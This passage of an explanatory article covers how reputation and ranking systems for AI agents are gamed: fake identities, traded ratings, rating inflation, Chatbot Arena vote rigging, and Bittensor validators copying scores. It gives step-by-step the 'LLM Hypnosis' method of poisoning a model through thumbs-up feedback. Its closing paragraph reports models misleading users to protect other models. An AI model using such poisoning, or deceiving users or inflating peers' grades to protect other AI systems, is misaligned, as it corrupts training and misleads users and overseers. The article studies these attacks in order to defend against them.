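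Another participant in the *ERC-8004* thread proposed that every agent put down a deposit and lose part of it if independent judges upheld a complaint. Anyone creating ten thousand fake agents would then have to fund a deposit for each one. But a rater doesn't need to register an agent, so raters would have to put down deposits too, and someone would still have to check the disputed work.

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) instead limits how much clients can lose even if they can't tell fake agents from real ones. Each participant extends a limited amount of trust, in dollars, to others. A client can pay a stranger only if a chain of these trust links connects them and every link has enough unused trust to cover the payment. The payment reserves that trust until the client gives feedback. Satisfied or neutral feedback frees it, and a complaint uses it up permanently.

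Suppose honest participants have extended a total of $20 of trust to agents that a cheat controls. The cheat can create 10,000 more agents and have them all vouch for one another, but this adds no trust from honest participants. Every payment from an honest client still has to cross the original trust links, which total $20, so honest clients never have more than $20 at risk at once.

A cheat could also pose as a client and file false complaints to destroy trust between honest participants. Zhang and colleagues limit this by making the cheat pay honest agents first and by capping the length of the chains. If a chain can have at most four links, each dollar paid to honest agents can destroy at most three dollars of trust between them. In their tests with up to 10,000 fake identities, losses stayed within these limits, and approving a typical payment cost 4 to 21 cents.

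This is a much stronger guarantee than a score, but it covers losses, not the quality of work. It also has to start with some participants everyone trusts, and it depends on clients noticing bad work. A client who is happy with an incorrect ledger will release the trust, and the agent can use it again for the next client.

### Starting again under a new name

An operator with a bad reputation can register again under a new name. Friedman and Resnick analysed this problem in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), using a model in which strangers meet repeatedly and can cheat or cooperate. If new names are free and newcomers are treated the same as everyone else, cheats can escape the consequences by changing names. The community can discourage this by treating newcomers worse until they have built up a record.

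Suppose an established bookkeeping agent earns $10 a job and a newcomer earns $4 for each of its first 20 jobs. Starting again under a new name then costs $120, so an owner won't abandon a good name for a fraud worth $100. But honest newcomers lose the same $120. Friedman and Resnick show that the community can't avoid a loss like this as long as people can change names freely. They consider charging for entry, which also burdens honest newcomers, and having a trusted intermediary give each person only one name, which can keep people anonymous without letting them start again.

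QuickNode's explorer puts newcomers at a disadvantage. It gives an agent with no feedback a score of 0, and QuickNode advises clients to ignore the score of any agent with fewer than five ratings or checks. But five fake ratings on Base cost less than two cents, so a cheat can skip the wait an honest newcomer faces. Zhang and colleagues instead charge new providers a fee for their first link to a trusted participant, which is harder to fake.

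Under ERC-8004, owners can also sell an agent's identity, and the ratings go with it. A buyer could get years of good reviews and then connect the name to a cheaper model. The original owner could also switch models without selling. Clients would be safer if platforms showed when an agent last changed owners or models, and gave more weight to ratings since then.

### Bought and traded praise

The rule against rating one's own agent doesn't stop two owners from agreeing to praise each other's agents, or one owner from using a new wallet to rate their own. The obvious remedy is to accept ratings only from paying customers, and Xiong and colleagues recommend tying each rating to a payment or a verified task.

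Proof of payment is less useful when the owner is on both sides of the sale. An owner who pays their own agent $1,000 from another wallet gets the money back. The fake sales cost $100 if the platform takes a 10% commission, and only the transaction fees if it takes none. Weighting ratings by the amount paid has the same weakness, and it lets the owner buy more influence by paying their agent a larger sum. But in Zhang and colleagues' system, payments between a cheater's own agents create no new trust from honest participants.

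A real client who gets a refund in return for a good review is harder to deal with, because the payment and the task are also genuine. A platform can look for refunds that follow good ratings, but the owner may send the money some other way. Inspecting a sample of the work is more reliable because it doesn't depend on what the client was promised.

### Ratings that drift upwards

Ratings can lose their value even if nobody fakes or buys them. In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden studied a large online marketplace for freelance work. Between 2007 and 2016, the share of jobs that earned the top rating rose from about a third to about 85%. They attribute much of this to employers who don't want to harm a worker. As more workers get five stars, a four-star rating does more damage, so employers become even less willing to give one.

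The marketplace had also asked employers for private feedback that workers wouldn't see, and those ratings didn't rise in the same way. When it began publishing a summary of them, they started to inflate too. This is good evidence that publicity caused the inflation, because better work should have raised both kinds of rating from the start.

Rating inflation makes it much harder to tell good agents from mediocre ones. Suppose clients at first give five stars to a good agent 60% of the time and to a mediocre one 30% of the time. A platform needs about 20 ratings of each before the difference is twice its standard error. If the figures rise to 95% and 90%, the platform needs about 220 ratings of each.

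Clients may feel less sorry for software than for a freelancer, so agents' ratings might inflate more slowly. But clients may want to be kind to a small firm that depends on its agent's reputation, and the owner may press them for five stars. To limit inflation, a platform can keep individual ratings private, though it still has to publish some information based on them if they are to help clients choose. It can also ask clients which of two agents did better. Each vote for one agent then counts against another, so all the agents' scores can't rise together.

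### Gaming Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena ranks models by the votes of visitors, who compare two models' answers and learn which models wrote them only after voting. The ranking can influence sales and investment, so developers have good reason to try to raise their models' positions. Researchers have studied it more closely than any other reputation system for AI.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few large developers could test many unreleased versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and publish only the result they liked best. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. If all 27 were equally good and each score had a typical error of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high by luck alone.

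Fresh votes after the release can correct a lucky score, but not the score of a model that the developer has tuned to voters' tastes, because new voters will like it too. In April 2025 an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, optimised for conversation, reached second place. The model Meta released to the public later ranked 32nd. The site's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that the submitted model was customised, and they changed their policies.

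Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received less than a third. In their experiment, training on Arena data roughly doubled a model's win rate on a test of similar questions. An AI judge scored that test, so the result shows the data can be valuable but not how far a model would rise in the real ranking.

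The operators replied that their policy on testing unreleased models was public, that any developer could submit models, and that it wasn't unfair if some chose to submit more than others. They also disputed some of the study's figures. Equal access is a reasonable standard for running tests, but readers of the ranking still can't tell whether a score is a developer's only result or the best of 27. Publishing every result would solve that problem, whoever is right about fairness.

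Outsiders can also manipulate the ranking if they can work out which model wrote an answer. Huang and colleagues identified the model with more than 95% accuracy in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025). In an offline simulation of the site, roughly a thousand votes were enough to move a chosen model up or down.

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) found that an attacker could raise a model's rank with only hundreds of votes, although the site's records contained about 1.7 million. The site calculates all the scores together, so a vote between two other models can also affect the favoured model's rank. By choosing those votes carefully, the attacker can use almost every comparison, rather than only the few in which the favoured model appears.

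A small number of votes can change the ranking because the scores near the top are close. If a model has won half of 3,000 comparisons, 100 false wins would raise its score by about 11 points, which may be enough to pass the model above it. Both studies simulated their attacks, so they don't show that anyone had rigged the real ranking. Huang and colleagues worked with the site's developers on defences, including ways to detect automated voting and unusual patterns. These defences make an attack harder, but a model developer with a lot to gain from a higher rank may still try.

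### Poisoned feedback

A false rating on a leaderboard misleads the people who read it. If a developer trains on the rating, it can change what the model tells everyone. In *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), Hilel and colleagues showed how an ordinary user could do this with nothing but prompts and the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons:

1. The attacker asks the model to choose at random between a normal answer and one with a planted falsehood, and supplies the text of both.
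2. If the model gives the false answer, the attacker presses thumbs-up. If it gives the normal one, the attacker presses thumbs-down.
3. The developer later trains the model on these ratings along with everyone else's.

Hilel and colleagues used the method to insert invented facts, insecure coding habits and fake financial news. After training, the model was more likely to repeat the planted material even when the prompt didn't mention it. The attacker doesn't need access to the weights or the training system.

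The researchers ran these experiments on models they had trained themselves, and a commercial developer may filter feedback or combine it with other rewards. Still, attackers have an advantage because few people rate anything. If ratings were as rare as hearts were for Meta's assistant, 100 false ratings added to the genuine ones from a million messages would make up about 9% of the total.

Developers can limit how much any one account contributes, though this depends on recognising when one person has many accounts. They can also discard ratings of answers whose text the user dictated, but this would miss subtler prompts. Checking factual claims before training on them is slower, but it lets developers remove falsehoods no matter who supplied them.

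Bookkeeping agents would be exposed to a version of this attack. A client who wanted laptops booked as office supplies could approve every wrong entry and reject every correct one, without lying about who they are. If the developer shared what the agent learned, other clients would get the same mistake.

### Validators that copy one another

Some systems pay people to rate AI models, which gives the raters a reason to collect the pay without doing the work. Bittensor is a blockchain network in which operators called miners provide AI services and others called validators score them. The network combines the scores, giving more weight to validators with more money at stake, and pays validators more when their scores are close to the consensus. For much of the network's history, the scores were public, so a validator could copy other validators' scores and earn rewards without testing any miners.

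Copying can even pay better than honest scoring. Suppose five honest validators each score a miner with a typical error of 10 points, and the consensus is their average. Each validator's score will typically be about 9 points from the consensus. If the miner's quality hasn't changed, a copier who submits the previous round's average will typically be only about 6 points away, because averaging removes much of the individual error.

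Bittensor's developers responded with commit-reveal, in which validators submit hidden scores and reveal them later, so copiers have only old scores to copy. In this example, that helps only if the miner's true quality changes by more than about 6 points before the scores become public. The scheme is therefore least effective where miners' quality is stable, and a long delay also keeps honest clients from seeing the scores.

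Replacing human validators with AI models might not remove the conflict of interest. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that models sometimes mislead users to protect another model, and a model might likewise inflate its peers' grades to protect them.
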